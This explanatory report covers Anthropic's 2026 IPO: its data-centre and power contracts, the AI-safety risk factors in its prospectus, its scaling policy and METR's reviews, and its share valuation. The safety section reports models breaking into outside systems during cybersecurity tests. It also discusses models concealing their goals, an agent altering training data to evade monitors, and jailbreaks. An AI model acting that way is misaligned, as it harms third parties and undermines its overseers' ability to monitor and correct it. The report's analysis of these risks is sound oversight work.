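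The new route makes Anthropic less dependent on Google's cloud business, but it still relies on Google in other ways. Many of the chips are Google's TPUs, and Google has also agreed to support the rent on five Fluidstack sites if Fluidstack stops paying, according to Epoch AI. That agreement helped the companies building the sites borrow money. Google could keep considerable influence over data centres meant to make Anthropic independent of its rivals.

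### Buildings first, chips later

Anthropic secures data centres and their power first and commits to most of the chips later. Hong (2026), in *Anthropic inks $3.4 billion deal for gas-powered data centers*, quotes the company's explanation that data centres take longer to arrange but "represent a smaller fraction of total compute costs". Transformers, turbines and substations can take years to obtain, much longer than Anthropic's usual lead time for compute.

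Loans that Epoch AI identified suggest that the chips cost about three times as much as the buildings, though the loans don't cover the whole cost of either. Five companies borrowed about $15.2 billion to build the five Fluidstack sites, which have 1.43 GW of computing capacity, or $10.6 billion per gigawatt. Lenders provided roughly $35 billion for a little over 1 GW of TPU systems. By signing for a building early, Anthropic commits to about a quarter of the total cost and can put off the rest until it knows more about demand.

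If demand is lower than expected, Anthropic has to pay for an empty building but not for the chips to fill it. So far it has kept this flexibility for only some of its chips, because it is already committed to $161.2 billion of Broadcom chip leases. It has more flexibility with the additional TPUs it expects to use from 2028 to 2031, because their price has not been set.

Having buildings ready also lets Anthropic use its chips sooner. Parekh reports an estimate that the Louisiana campus could earn at least an extra $1.3 billion if it opened one month early and used all its compute to serve customers. At that rate, 4 GW would earn about $21 billion a month, nearly four times Anthropic's actual revenue in the third quarter. Actual revenue is lower mainly because Anthropic uses most of its compute for research. The estimate also assumes unmet demand, which was doubtful in August and September.

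Uko (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic scramble for smaller data centers*, reported that the two companies have also been looking for sites of only 20 to 30 MW because large campuses take time to build. Anthropic would need about ten of these sites to match the computing capacity of the Louisiana campus.

### Why Anthropic uses four kinds of chip

Anthropic runs its models on Amazon's Trainium, Google's TPUs, and GPUs from NVIDIA and AMD. Forkast reports that the 2 GW of chips in AMD's July agreement will start to arrive only in the first half of 2027, so AMD's share is probably small so far.

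The main advantage is access to more compute. Anthropic says demand has always exceeded its computing capacity, and a company that can use any of the four can take whatever is available. It can also run each task on the chip that does it most cheaply. Global Data Center Hub adds that a building leased today can take whichever chips are ready when it opens. The choice is limited, however, because chip systems differ in the power and cooling they need.

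The disadvantage of using several chip families is extra engineering. Each family has its own programming tools, and code that runs fast on a TPU may need rewriting for a GPU. Engineers must tune every new model for each family and check that its answers are equally good on all of them, because small differences in how chips round numbers can affect the results. Anthropic also had to write software to distribute work among the chips, which Forlini reports took "years of significant investment".

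Anthropic doesn't disclose the cost of the software that lets it use four kinds of chip. Even if it cost $1 billion a year, the software would only have to make compute about 1.4% cheaper to pay for itself, measured against the $69.8 billion due in the next year. But Anthropic has already agreed to much of that spending, and it can't threaten to take its minimum payments to Google and Amazon elsewhere. Its ability to switch chips gives it bargaining power only over new contracts, and a supplier with no spare capacity has little reason to lower its price. For now, using four kinds of chip probably does more to help Anthropic get compute than to lower the price it pays.

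### $482 million of equipment and $321.4 billion of leases

Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026. By 30 June it had signed leases worth $321.4 billion that had not yet begun, up from $50.2 billion six months earlier. These leases start between 2026 and 2028.

The leases are worth 667 times the capital spending, partly because they cover many years of rent while the spending covers only six months of purchases. If we assume the leases last ten years on average, Anthropic would pay about $32 billion a year in rent, about 33 times its capital spending of just under $1 billion a year.

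The leases cover chips as well as buildings. Broadcom's chip leases can account for at most $161.2 billion of the total, so at least about half must be for other things, most likely data centres. Parekh writes that Anthropic has also started to buy TPUs outright. It can't have bought many by the end of June, because at $35 billion per gigawatt the whole $482 million would pay for only about 14 MW.

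Other companies therefore own most of the assets, and their lenders and partners share the risk:

| Asset | Owner | Who else is exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rented cloud capacity | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, SpaceX and others | Their lenders and landlords |
| More than 1 GW of TPU systems | A company set up to buy and lease them | Lenders of about $35 billion, $29 billion of it guaranteed by Broadcom |
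| Five Fluidstack sites with 1.43 GW | The companies building them | Lenders of about $15.2 billion, and Google if Fluidstack stops paying |

The $29 billion guarantee comes from Cape Fear Advisors. All these loans depend on Anthropic's rent, with the guarantees as backup.

Much of the $321.4 billion is not yet on Anthropic's balance sheet, partly because the buildings aren't ready. As the leases begin over the next two years, it will appear there as a liability, alongside an asset for the right to use the property, although the landlords will still own the buildings.

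### Power contracts that last 20 years

Some of Anthropic's power and data centre contracts have initial terms of 20 years, with annual price increases. In a hypothetical contract, annual payments that started at $100 million and rose by 3% a year would reach $175 million in the twentieth year. They would total $2.69 billion, about a third more than at a constant price.

Some sites will generate their own electricity from natural gas, since a grid connection can take years. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Bears Fuel Costs for Planned Gas-Powered Data Centers* (2026) reports that the owners will pass the cost of fuel and related charges on to Anthropic. According to Global Data Center Hub, these charges have no cap. This protects the owners from rising gas prices, which makes it easier for them to borrow money to build the plants.

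Anthropic may also be buying generators itself. Hong, citing the *Financial Times*, reports that Anthropic agreed to pay $3.4 billion for 1.7 GW of gas generators, taking over orders that the equipment supplier OnePWR had placed with Caterpillar. The generators should become available over the next two years. Anthropic hasn't confirmed the deal, and OnePWR's financial adviser describes the buyer only as an AI lab. The price would be about seven times Anthropic's capital spending in the first half of the year, but at $2 billion per gigawatt, it would be a small fraction of the price of the chips the generators could power.

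The missing cap on fuel costs sounds more dangerous than it is. If all 1.7 GW ran without a break, the generators would produce 14.9 million megawatt-hours a year. Assume that each megawatt-hour takes 8 million British thermal units (MMBtu) of gas, a typical amount for large gas engines. A $1 rise in the price per MMBtu would then cost:

14.9 million × 8 × $1 = about $119 million a year

Even a $5 rise would cost about $0.6 billion a year, less than 1% of what Anthropic owes its suppliers in the next twelve months.

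A gas shortage would be worse. Anthropic expects data centres to cluster in places that allow on-site generation and to compete for the same pipelines. If a site the size of the Louisiana campus had no power for a month, Anthropic could pay about $200 million in rent for idle chips.

Anthropic has also guaranteed a power contract held by a US colocation provider, a company that rents out space, power and cooling for other companies' computers. If the provider doesn't pay for its electricity, Anthropic may have to pay up to $500 million. The guarantee lets a power company sign a long contract with a customer it might otherwise consider too risky.

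Anthropic has pledged to cover any increase in US consumers' electricity prices that its data centres cause, including the cost of new grid equipment. Equipment costs are easier to assign, because a utility can bill Anthropic for a substation instead of spreading the cost over every household. Estimating how much one company has raised the general price of electricity is much harder. If prices rise by 5% in a region where Anthropic, two other AI companies and a car factory have all expanded, Anthropic's share of the increase depends on how much prices would have risen without it, and the same is true for each of the other companies.

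On-site generation reduces demand on the grid but adds to demand for gas. If that raises heating bills, a pledge about electricity prices doesn't help households. Parekh describes a proposal that could cost them less. Data centres would agree to switch off for a few peak hours a year in return for a faster grid connection, and utilities could spread their fixed costs over more electricity sales.

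### Five-year chips and 20-year power

Broadcom's chip leases last five years, so a site with a 20-year power contract would need four sets of chips. Every five years, Anthropic would have to decide whether to replace them at $35 billion per gigawatt. If it chose not to after the first lease, it could still owe 15 years of payments for the site. Long building leases can create the same problem. TeraWulf, another bitcoin miner, has leased Anthropic about 401 MW at a Kentucky campus for 20 years, according to Cape Fear Advisors.

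The mismatch could also work in Anthropic's favour. New chips usually do more work with the same electricity, so a site with secure power can do more computing each time Anthropic replaces its hardware. If electricity stays scarce, a contract signed in 2026 could be valuable in 2036. But if better chips and models cut the electricity needed for each task faster than demand for AI grew, Anthropic would be paying for power it didn't need.

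Global Data Center Hub thinks the owners of the power plants carry the greater risk, because a chip lessor can take back its chips if Anthropic stops paying, while the owner of a gas plant built for Anthropic can't recover its investment that way. This seems too pessimistic about the plant. A five-year-old AI chip may be worth very little, while a gas generator can run for decades and can sometimes be moved. Old industrial sites can also be reused. Several of Anthropic's partners are turning former aluminium smelters and failed hydrogen projects into data centres because they already have grid connections. But those sites were attractive because AI companies were desperate for power, and AI companies might not need it so badly after a slump severe enough to stop Anthropic from paying its bills.

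## What the filing says about AI safety

About 94 of the roughly 300 pages in Anthropic's October prospectus are risk factors, which tell investors what could go wrong. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, puts them at 69,800 words, about four and a half times as many as in Meta's IPO filing. Many cover ordinary matters such as regulation and compute contracts, but others cover the possibility that AI, including Anthropic's own models, could cause a catastrophe. Anthropic revised one of these warnings twice in November. On 2 November it wrote that it might "imminently" reach the threshold its safety policy defines for AI dramatically speeding up AI research. On 10 November it wrote that it had met this threshold.

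### Why companies publish warnings

US securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the main risks of buying them, and leaving out an important one can lead to a lawsuit if the share price later falls. A specific warning also protects the company, because a court is less likely to find an optimistic forecast misleading when the same document explains how it could turn out wrong. Lawyers therefore tend to include every risk they can think of, and a company rarely suffers for listing too many.

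A risk warning can be misleading if it says something might happen when it already has. US courts have let investors sue Alphabet and Facebook over such warnings. A company about to list therefore has to check its own records before saying that something "may" or "could" happen.

Anthropic had little choice but to list human extinction as a risk in its prospectus. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amodei has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at between 10% and 25%. If the prospectus hadn't mentioned the risk, investors who lost money after an AI disaster, or after strict new laws passed for fear of one, could have quoted that estimate in court.

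### The dangers listed in October

In the October version, Anthropic warns of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledges that people inside the company share this concern. The danger comes partly from people who misuse AI, for example to attack computer networks, and partly from misalignment, which means that a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. A misaligned model could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

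According to Mills, Anthropic also reports that four of its models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and accessed somebody's personal information. Anthropic found no evidence that the models had goals beyond their assigned tasks or tried to evade oversight. This is somewhat reassuring about misalignment but not about containment, since a model can break into the wrong system while pursuing its assigned task.

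Future incidents may be harder to detect. Claude writes much of Anthropic's code and does a growing share of its research, including safety research, so a misaligned model could weaken the work meant to detect it. Models have also become better at concealing their objectives, and Anthropic warns that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result". If it does, a good test result would be weaker evidence of alignment in a highly capable model than in a simple one.

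Anthropic warns that insurance might not cover a catastrophe, because "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity. Anthropic would have to cover an uninsured loss from its own assets, and it needs much of its $266 billion of liquidity for compute. Shareholders can't lose more than they paid for their shares, so victims would bear any damage that the company couldn't pay for. The warning therefore understates the risk to the public, because it describes the risk to investors.

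Anthropic also warns that additional safety testing could hurt its competitive position, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). In the October version of the filing, the company disclosed a delay of more than a month in training a model. Such delays can be expensive because Anthropic depends heavily on its newest models. Third-quarter revenue averaged about $5.7 billion a month, so if a new model raised sales by 10%, releasing it a month late would cost roughly $0.6 billion.

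### When mission and profit conflict

Anthropic acknowledges that its success depends on having the best models, and that their capabilities may "advance more rapidly than our ability to develop, validate, and implement" safety measures. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core business plan as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build successively better AI systems. On this reading, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals without it, and so presents the same process as both a business necessity and a danger.

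Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may accept lower profits for the sake of safety, but the law doesn't set how much profit they should give up. Only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance profit and mission, which usually excludes the people most at risk from a careless decision.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is meant to give Anthropic's mission more weight. Its trustees can generally elect and remove most of the directors, so they could replace a board that neglected safety. Under the Responsible Scaling Policy, they receive briefings on risk, approve outside reviewers and can ask for an outside review. But the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is good enough. They need the approval of the board and the Trust only if their case for going ahead depends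 heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. The board must consult the Trust before changing the policy but doesn't need its consent. Mowshowitz adds that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, and thinks it looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Trust will have more power once enough founders have left.

Anthropic did give up business in its dispute with the Pentagon. It refused to let the US government use its models for every lawful purpose, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Department of War declared the company a supply-chain risk. Nolan reports that a district court largely sided with Anthropic in August, but a divided appeals panel upheld the designation in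 September. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. It warns investors that, whatever the outcome, customers may delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts.

### Three versions of one warning

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared the paragraph on accelerating research in the October filing and the first two amendments.

| Version | Missed accelerations | The policy's threshold |
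| --- | --- | --- |
| 26 October | Anthropic might notice one only afterwards | No warning that it was close |
| 2 November | This had already happened and might happen again | Anthropic "may imminently meet" it, but no current model exceeds it |
| 10 November | Same as 2 November | Anthropic has met it |

The admission about the past got less attention than the threshold, but it is at least as important because Anthropic plans to strengthen its safeguards when research reaches a certain pace. If the company can fail to notice a large acceleration until it is over, the safeguards may come too late. The edit also looks like the work of a careful lawyer, since the October wording described something that had already happened as only a possibility.

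Anthropic supported its 2 November warning about "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI" with internal measurements and expectations for future models, rather than the performance of existing ones. It also wrote that it was considering human review and approval for certain research tasks that its models now do automatically. IT之家's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), which closely follows TechCrunch's report on the amendment, adds that Anthropic doesn't intend to let Claude design frontier models entirely by itself without effective human oversight, even if that becomes technically possible. The company was considering a policy change to guarantee this.

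The finding of 10 November also concerns future models. A day earlier, Anthropic had published a system card, a safety and capability report, for its new model Claude Mythos 5.2. The company didn't think this model met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". The two documents don't contradict each other, because a company can expect a research programme to accelerate before any existing model can take it over. But Anthropic hasn't told investors which future models it means, how much acceleration it expects from them, or when.

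### What counts as dramatic acceleration

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) sets thresholds for several dangers, including help with biological weapons. The one in the November filings concerns automated research. Anthropic meets it if either of these is true:

- Its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- AI capabilities are improving twice as fast as they would without much help from AI, or Anthropic expects them to, and automation of research is a likely cause.

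Anthropic says it has met the threshold because of the expected acceleration. Mythos 5.2 doesn't seem close to replacing its researchers.

The policy sets four conditions for counting the pace of progress as doubled. Progress must be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant AI help, and twice as fast as the fastest progress it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Automation, and not just extra staff or compute, must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling. The trend must also seem likely to bring more acceleration if it continues.

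The policy gives a numerical example. Suppose that in a normal year a developer uses three times as much compute and its methods become three times as efficient. Together these have the effect of a ninefold increase in compute. Doubling the pace means fitting two such years into one:

3 × 3 = 9

9 × 9 = 81

Doubling researchers' productivity would not be enough to reach the 81-fold threshold. If it made methods improve twice as fast, they would become nine times as efficient in a year instead of three times. With compute still tripling, the total gain would be 27-fold, or one and a half normal years of progress. Reaching 81-fold without faster growth in compute would require methods to become 27 times as efficient, which is three years' improvement in one. Anthropic could therefore automate a lot of research and still fall short.

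### How much of the work Claude does

Anthropic's figures show rapid growth in automation. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and that engineers were shipping about eight times as much code per quarter as before 2025. In October, Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 90% of its code contributions in September. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

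Code is a poor measure of research progress because a model can write a lot of it without producing a better idea. In September, Anthropic published a more relevant estimate, that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind this estimate, so they were in effect rating their own contribution.

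Even if the 26% is right, it is too small to double the pace by itself. Suppose that Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before. Research would then be about 1.35 times as fast:

1 ÷ (1 − 0.26) = 1.35

The true effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that humans lead, or smaller, because checking its results takes time. The growth in the share of work Claude leads is more striking than its level. That share rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months, and on the same simple assumption, the pace would double once it reached half.

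Anthropic's August risk report said that AI had sped up the company's research by less than a factor of two. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) says the company described its research as significantly faster because of AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, read the unredacted report and thought the public version understated the acceleration. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, the private figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the policy's example, that would be a 76-fold increase in a year, compared with 81-fold at the threshold.

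METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking it had not. Because the factor is so close to two, whether it had done so depends heavily on how much of the acceleration AI caused. Anthropic was fairly confident that other factors had caused the faster progress of 2025, but thought its models had been a key factor in keeping up the pace since then.

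Anthropic calls much of its evidence "lagging indicators". A benchmark score shows how good a finished model is, months after the research that produced it. Waiting for such scores would mean acting late, which is a good reason to consider forecasts too. But outsiders can check a measurement more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts for future models from the public.

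### What the policy requires once the threshold is met

Meeting the threshold doesn't oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down. The policy lists what Anthropic plans to do itself and, separately, what it thinks the whole industry should do. The industry measures are much more demanding, and Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

| Area | Anthropic's own plan | Recommendation for the industry |
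| --- | --- | --- |
| Security | Ambitious research projects on protection against the best-resourced attackers | Make theft or misuse of models unlikely to help even well-resourced attackers cause a catastrophe |
| Insiders | Log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats | Apply effective controls to everyone, including the chief executive |
| Alignment | Test Claude's behaviour systematically and examine its inner workings | Make a strong case that models lack dangerous goals or are unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own |
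| Jailbreaks | Become better at finding them than all bug-bounty participants together | Make safeguards hard to bypass even for expert teams |

A jailbreak is a way to get a model to ignore its restrictions, and a bug bounty pays outsiders to find such weaknesses. Anthropic also plans to publish risk reports on its progress with these measures and have at least one independent expert review the reports.

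One of Anthropic's own safety measures was largely in place before November. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes an automated system for finding jailbreaks, which the company compared with bug bounties held between April and September. Anthropic declared the goal complete on 6 October, almost three months early, but the comparison covered only the filters that block help with biological weapons, while the policy refers to safeguards in general.

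The plan to log everything could help catch an AI agent that changes the data used to train the next model so that the new model hides certain behaviour. A human reviewer might never see that change among the thousands that agents make. With complete logs, another AI system could flag it, and investigators could trace which agent made it and what else that agent had accessed or changed. This works only if the monitoring system is reliable and the agent can't alter the logs.

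The rules require a full outside review only when a risk report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that Anthropic concludes has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's November conclusion was about future models and its general rate of progress, so on a strict reading no existing model triggers the requirement. Anthropic could use this possible gap to avoid a full review. It may not matter in practice, since Anthropic lists outside review among its plans for the threshold and METR has already reviewed parts of the August report.

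### The promise to pause

Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set out capability levels and the protections each one required to keep risk acceptable, and included a commitment to pause development. Anthropic dropped that unilateral commitment in February 2026.

Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research on the best models. Some of its commitments apply only when it is confident that competitors are taking similar precautions, and it promised to "strongly consider" a pause in other cases.

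The argument has some force, because one company's restraint does little good if a less careful rival takes its place within months. But every leading developer can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, nobody pauses. Anthropic also conceded that the situation it feared, in which keeping its firm promise would be harmful, had "not yet arisen". It could have kept the promise and added an exception for that situation instead of giving the promise up.

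This decision is one of the main complaints in a statement that the Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, organised on 18 November, the day before trading began. The signers call Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accuse it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The Center counted more than 1,000 signatures by 24 November, including those of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the physicist Max Tegmark. Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026) reports similar criticism from the Future of Life Institute, which Tegmark chairs. The signers of the Center's statement distrust Anthropic but do not all agree on what it should do instead, and some want AI development to go faster.

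Mowshowitz's reading of the business plan makes the accusation of racing hard to dismiss. Anthropic's defenders mostly argue that it is better to race and set a good example than to leave the race to others. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when job candidates choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, which then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the field.

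Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. He would stop if he no longer believed this. But he thinks the industry has to slow down, and proposes a law with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Anthropic has started working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access much like an employee's. According to Mowshowitz, however, Anthropic makes clear in the October filing that it won't slow down on its own.

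The two sides therefore agree on more than the statement suggests. Both regard uncontrolled self-improvement as dangerous, and a law that bound every developer would answer much of the criticism. They disagree about what Anthropic should do until such a law exists. Anthropic would mainly lose influence by stopping if rivals quickly took its place, but slowing down would help even without a law if its releases push rivals to move faster. Amodei's story about job candidates shows that competitors copy Anthropic's safety practices, but it doesn't show how much they also copy its speed.

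### METR's reviews

METR's criticism is narrower, and it is better informed because METR has seen confidential material. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the part of Anthropic's February risk report that rated the catastrophic risk from automated research as very low, and concluded that the report didn't adequately support that rating.

In October METR published a review of another claim, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause such harm and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR called the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring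 was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

Limited capability is a poor basis for long-term reassurance because it can make July's models safe without making their successors safe. Anthropic now expects progress to accelerate. If it is right, limited capability, which was METR's main reason for agreeing, will stop applying sooner.

Anthropic says its redactions remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable safety argument, since a careless competitor could use instructions for faster AI research. Other competitors could use them too, so the redactions also protect Anthropic's business. Only a reviewer with access to the full text can judge whether Anthropic has removed more than safety requires.

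### Caution, legal prudence or marketing?

A warning that AI may soon improve itself can also promote the company that issues it. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's warning over AI self-improvement has a hidden message* asked in June whether a similar announcement was "marketing hype and bluster". IT之家 notes that sceptics could say the same of the amended filing, because a prospectus is also promotional. The timing also invites suspicion, because Anthropic declared that the threshold had been met on the day it began pitching its shares to investors.

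The details don't fit this explanation well. METR thought Anthropic's public risk report in August understated the acceleration, whereas a company looking for publicity would have exaggerated it. In November Anthropic put its conclusion among the risk factors, and Zinner checked the company's newsroom and policy page two days later and found no separate announcement. METR's figure of 1.97 also shows that the claim had some basis in private data months before the roadshow.

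Legal caution better explains the wording and timing. Anthropic had to correct its warning about missed accelerations once it knew it had missed one. It also couldn't safely sell shares using a document that said "may imminently" after deciding that the threshold had been met. The warning can still be sincere, because a legal duty to disclose a conclusion gives a company no reason to invent one, and Anthropic's private figures were already close to the threshold in July.

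The warning is much weaker evidence of caution, because caution shows in what a company gives up. Anthropic accepted a real commercial cost in its dispute with the Pentagon, and Amodei says it has given up revenue or much of its lead many other times. But before it reached this threshold, it dropped its promise to pause, which made the threshold much easier to declare. Under a policy that might have required a pause, the same finding could have disrupted the IPO. The softer policy may have made Anthropic more willing to admit how fast its research was moving, but also made the admission less useful as a safeguard.

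Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so the next one is due by about mid-February 2027. It should provide better evidence, and could show how many of the planned measures are working and whether humans now have to approve research that Claude does automatically. Requiring approval could leave compute idle while agents wait. Anthropic probably spent at least $6.8 billion on compute for research and other internal uses in the third quarter, so leaving 5% of that capacity idle would waste about $340 million a quarter.

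## How investors priced the company

Despite the warnings, demand was strong enough for Anthropic to price 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November, up from the 825 million it had planned to sell at $70 to $78. The IPO raised $81.3 billion, more than any earlier one. SpaceX had raised $75.0 billion in June, according to AllMind.

Both companies also gave their banks an option to buy 15% more shares. With those shares, Anthropic's sale raised $93.5 billion and SpaceX's raised $86.25 billion. Some reports give a figure of $107.3 billion for Anthropic, which includes the suppliers' private placement but not the option shares, so it isn't comparable with either SpaceX total.

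Anthropic received $91.6 billion of the $93.5 billion, and existing shareholders who sold 23.6 million shares received the rest. The company's liquidity after the placement was therefore about $264 billion, slightly less than the $266 billion it would have had with the full proceeds. The banks charged $0.56 a share, or 0.7% of the price.

### The first eleven trading days

The table shows the share price since the offering. A dagger (†) marks a derived figure.

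| Date | Price | Compared with $83 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Week of 23 November, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 3 December, close | about $121† | +46% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% |
| 4 December, 9:47 in New York | $114.44 | +38% |

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) reports that the price fell from $111.50 to about $97 within half an hour of the first trade. Anyone who bought at the opening had lost 13% by the close. Stan's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* (2026) reports that US indexes also hit seven-month lows that day.

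The following week the shares fell below the $83 offer price, but the banks no longer needed to buy any. They had sold 1,127 million shares but initially received only 980 million from Anthropic, so they owed investors another 147 million, which they could buy from Anthropic at $83 or in the market. Buying in the market at the first day's closing price would have cost about $2.1 billion more, so they bought the shares from Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Exercises Full IPO Greenshoe, Removing Potential Stock Support* (2026) points out that this removed a possible source of demand. If the banks had waited, the fall below $83 would have given them a reason to buy up to 147 million shares in the market, which might have slowed the decline.

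The recovery was just as fast. AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026) reports a gain of 15.9% on 30 November. On 3 December the shares rose another 8.3% to a record close, according to *Anthropic股价上涨8.3%，收于历史新高* (2026) in the Chinese business newspaper 每日经济新闻. The next morning they reached $124.17 and then dropped to $114.44, 5.45% below the previous close, the same newspaper reported in *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌 跌幅扩大至5.5%* (2026).

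Many AI shares fell on 4 December. Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026) reports that OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This could be good for Anthropic if OpenAI's customers are switching to Claude, or bad if businesses are spending less on AI than investors expected.

### One price, several valuations

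At $83 a share, Anthropic's market value was $1.03 trillion, $1.10 trillion or $1.51 trillion, depending on which shares one counts. The table uses the share counts that Cape Fear Advisors took from the final prospectus. Each multiple is the market value divided by $67.8 billion, which is four times third-quarter revenue.

| Shares counted | Number (billions) | Value at $83 | Multiple at $83 | Value at $121 | Multiple at $121 |
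| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Outstanding for accounting purposes | 12.37 | $1.03 trillion | 15 | $1.50 trillion | 22 |
| Legally outstanding | 13.22 | $1.10 trillion | 16 | $1.60 trillion | 24 |
| All shares that existing plans and notes can create | 18.14 | $1.51 trillion | 22 | $2.19 trillion | 32 |

The first two counts differ by the 847 million shares in the Public Benefit Fund, which a subsidiary of Anthropic holds. Neither includes the 147 million shares from the banks' option, which raise the legal count to 13.37 billion and the value at $83 a share to $1.11 trillion.

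The largest share count is about 4.9 billion higher than the legal count. Amazon's remaining notes account for 1.5 billion of the difference. The rest is mainly staff options and share units, along with vested donation matches and shares held back from acquisitions.

Cape Fear Advisors count options by the treasury method, which assumes that the company uses the money employees pay for their shares to buy back stock. If an employee has options on 100 shares at $20 each, exercising them brings the company $2,000. At a share price of $83, that buys back 24 shares, so the options add 76 shares to the count.

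The largest share count gives the best estimate of what investors think the whole business is worth, because most of the extra shares represent claims that people or companies already hold. The estimate is a little too high, since some employees will leave before their units vest. Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) put it at $1.5 trillion.

The choice of share count can change the valuation more than a large move in the share price. *How to Read an AI Headline* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that when Anthropic announced its range of $70 to $78 a share, headlines valued the company at anything from $968 billion to $1.405 trillion. On any single count, the top of the price range gives a valuation only 11% above the bottom. Market data sites can add to the confusion. On the first trading day, Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed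 a market value of $1.27 trillion at $96 a share, which fits the legal count. But it listed only 7.58 billion shares outstanding, probably because that number leaves out some share classes.

### Is 22 times revenue a lot?

Alphabet and Meta traded at 8.4 and 6.7 times revenue in late October, according to Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX has traded at more than 90 times revenue, according to The Irish Times' *The AI bubble question* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s IPO and Private Placement Generate $119.5 Billion* (2026) reports that OpenAI has cut its target for a private funding round to $1.25 trillion. That would be 25 times annualised revenue of $50 billion, a slightly higher multiple than Anthropic's at $83.

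Part of the company's price reflects its cash. Subtracting the $131.8 billion it held in September and the $117.6 billion raised in the share sales, before fees, lowers the multiple from 22 to about 18.5. But much of this money will go on compute, so investors can't treat it as spare.

Cape Fear Advisors also estimate how much of an IPO price pays for growth that hasn't happened yet. They value the company's latest revenue at the multiples of Alphabet and Meta and treat the rest of the price as payment for growth. That share was 56–65% for Facebook in 2012, at most 19% for Google in 2004, 91–92% for SpaceX, and 62–70% for Anthropic at $83. Anthropic's buyers have already paid for much of its future growth, so they can profit from less of it than Google's buyers could.

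### How much growth would justify $83?

The following calculation makes five assumptions:

- An investor buys at $83, which values the company at $1,505 billion on the largest share count.
- The investor wants a return of 10% a year for ten years, about twice the 5.02% yield on ten-year US government bonds on 4 December.
- Anthropic pays no dividends, so the whole return has to come from a higher share price.
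- Anthropic creates no shares beyond those already counted.
- After ten years, the company trades at 7.5 times revenue, midway between Meta and Alphabet today.

Anthropic would then need to be worth about $3.9 trillion in ten years and have annual revenue of about $521 billion:

$1,505 billion × 1.10¹⁰ = about $3,905 billion

$3,905 billion ÷ 7.5 = about $521 billion

The growth this requires depends heavily on next year's revenue. Cape Fear Advisors use two figures for that revenue, $82 billion and $193 billion, and both can be reproduced from the third-quarter slowdown. The lower figure is roughly the total for the next four quarters if quarterly growth keeps falling by two thirds, from 47% to 15%, 5%, 2% and then almost nothing. The higher is roughly the total if growth stays at 47%.

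Nine years of growth remain after that first year:

(521 ÷ 82)^(1/9) = 1.23, or 23% a year

(521 ÷ 193)^(1/9) = 1.12, or 12% a year

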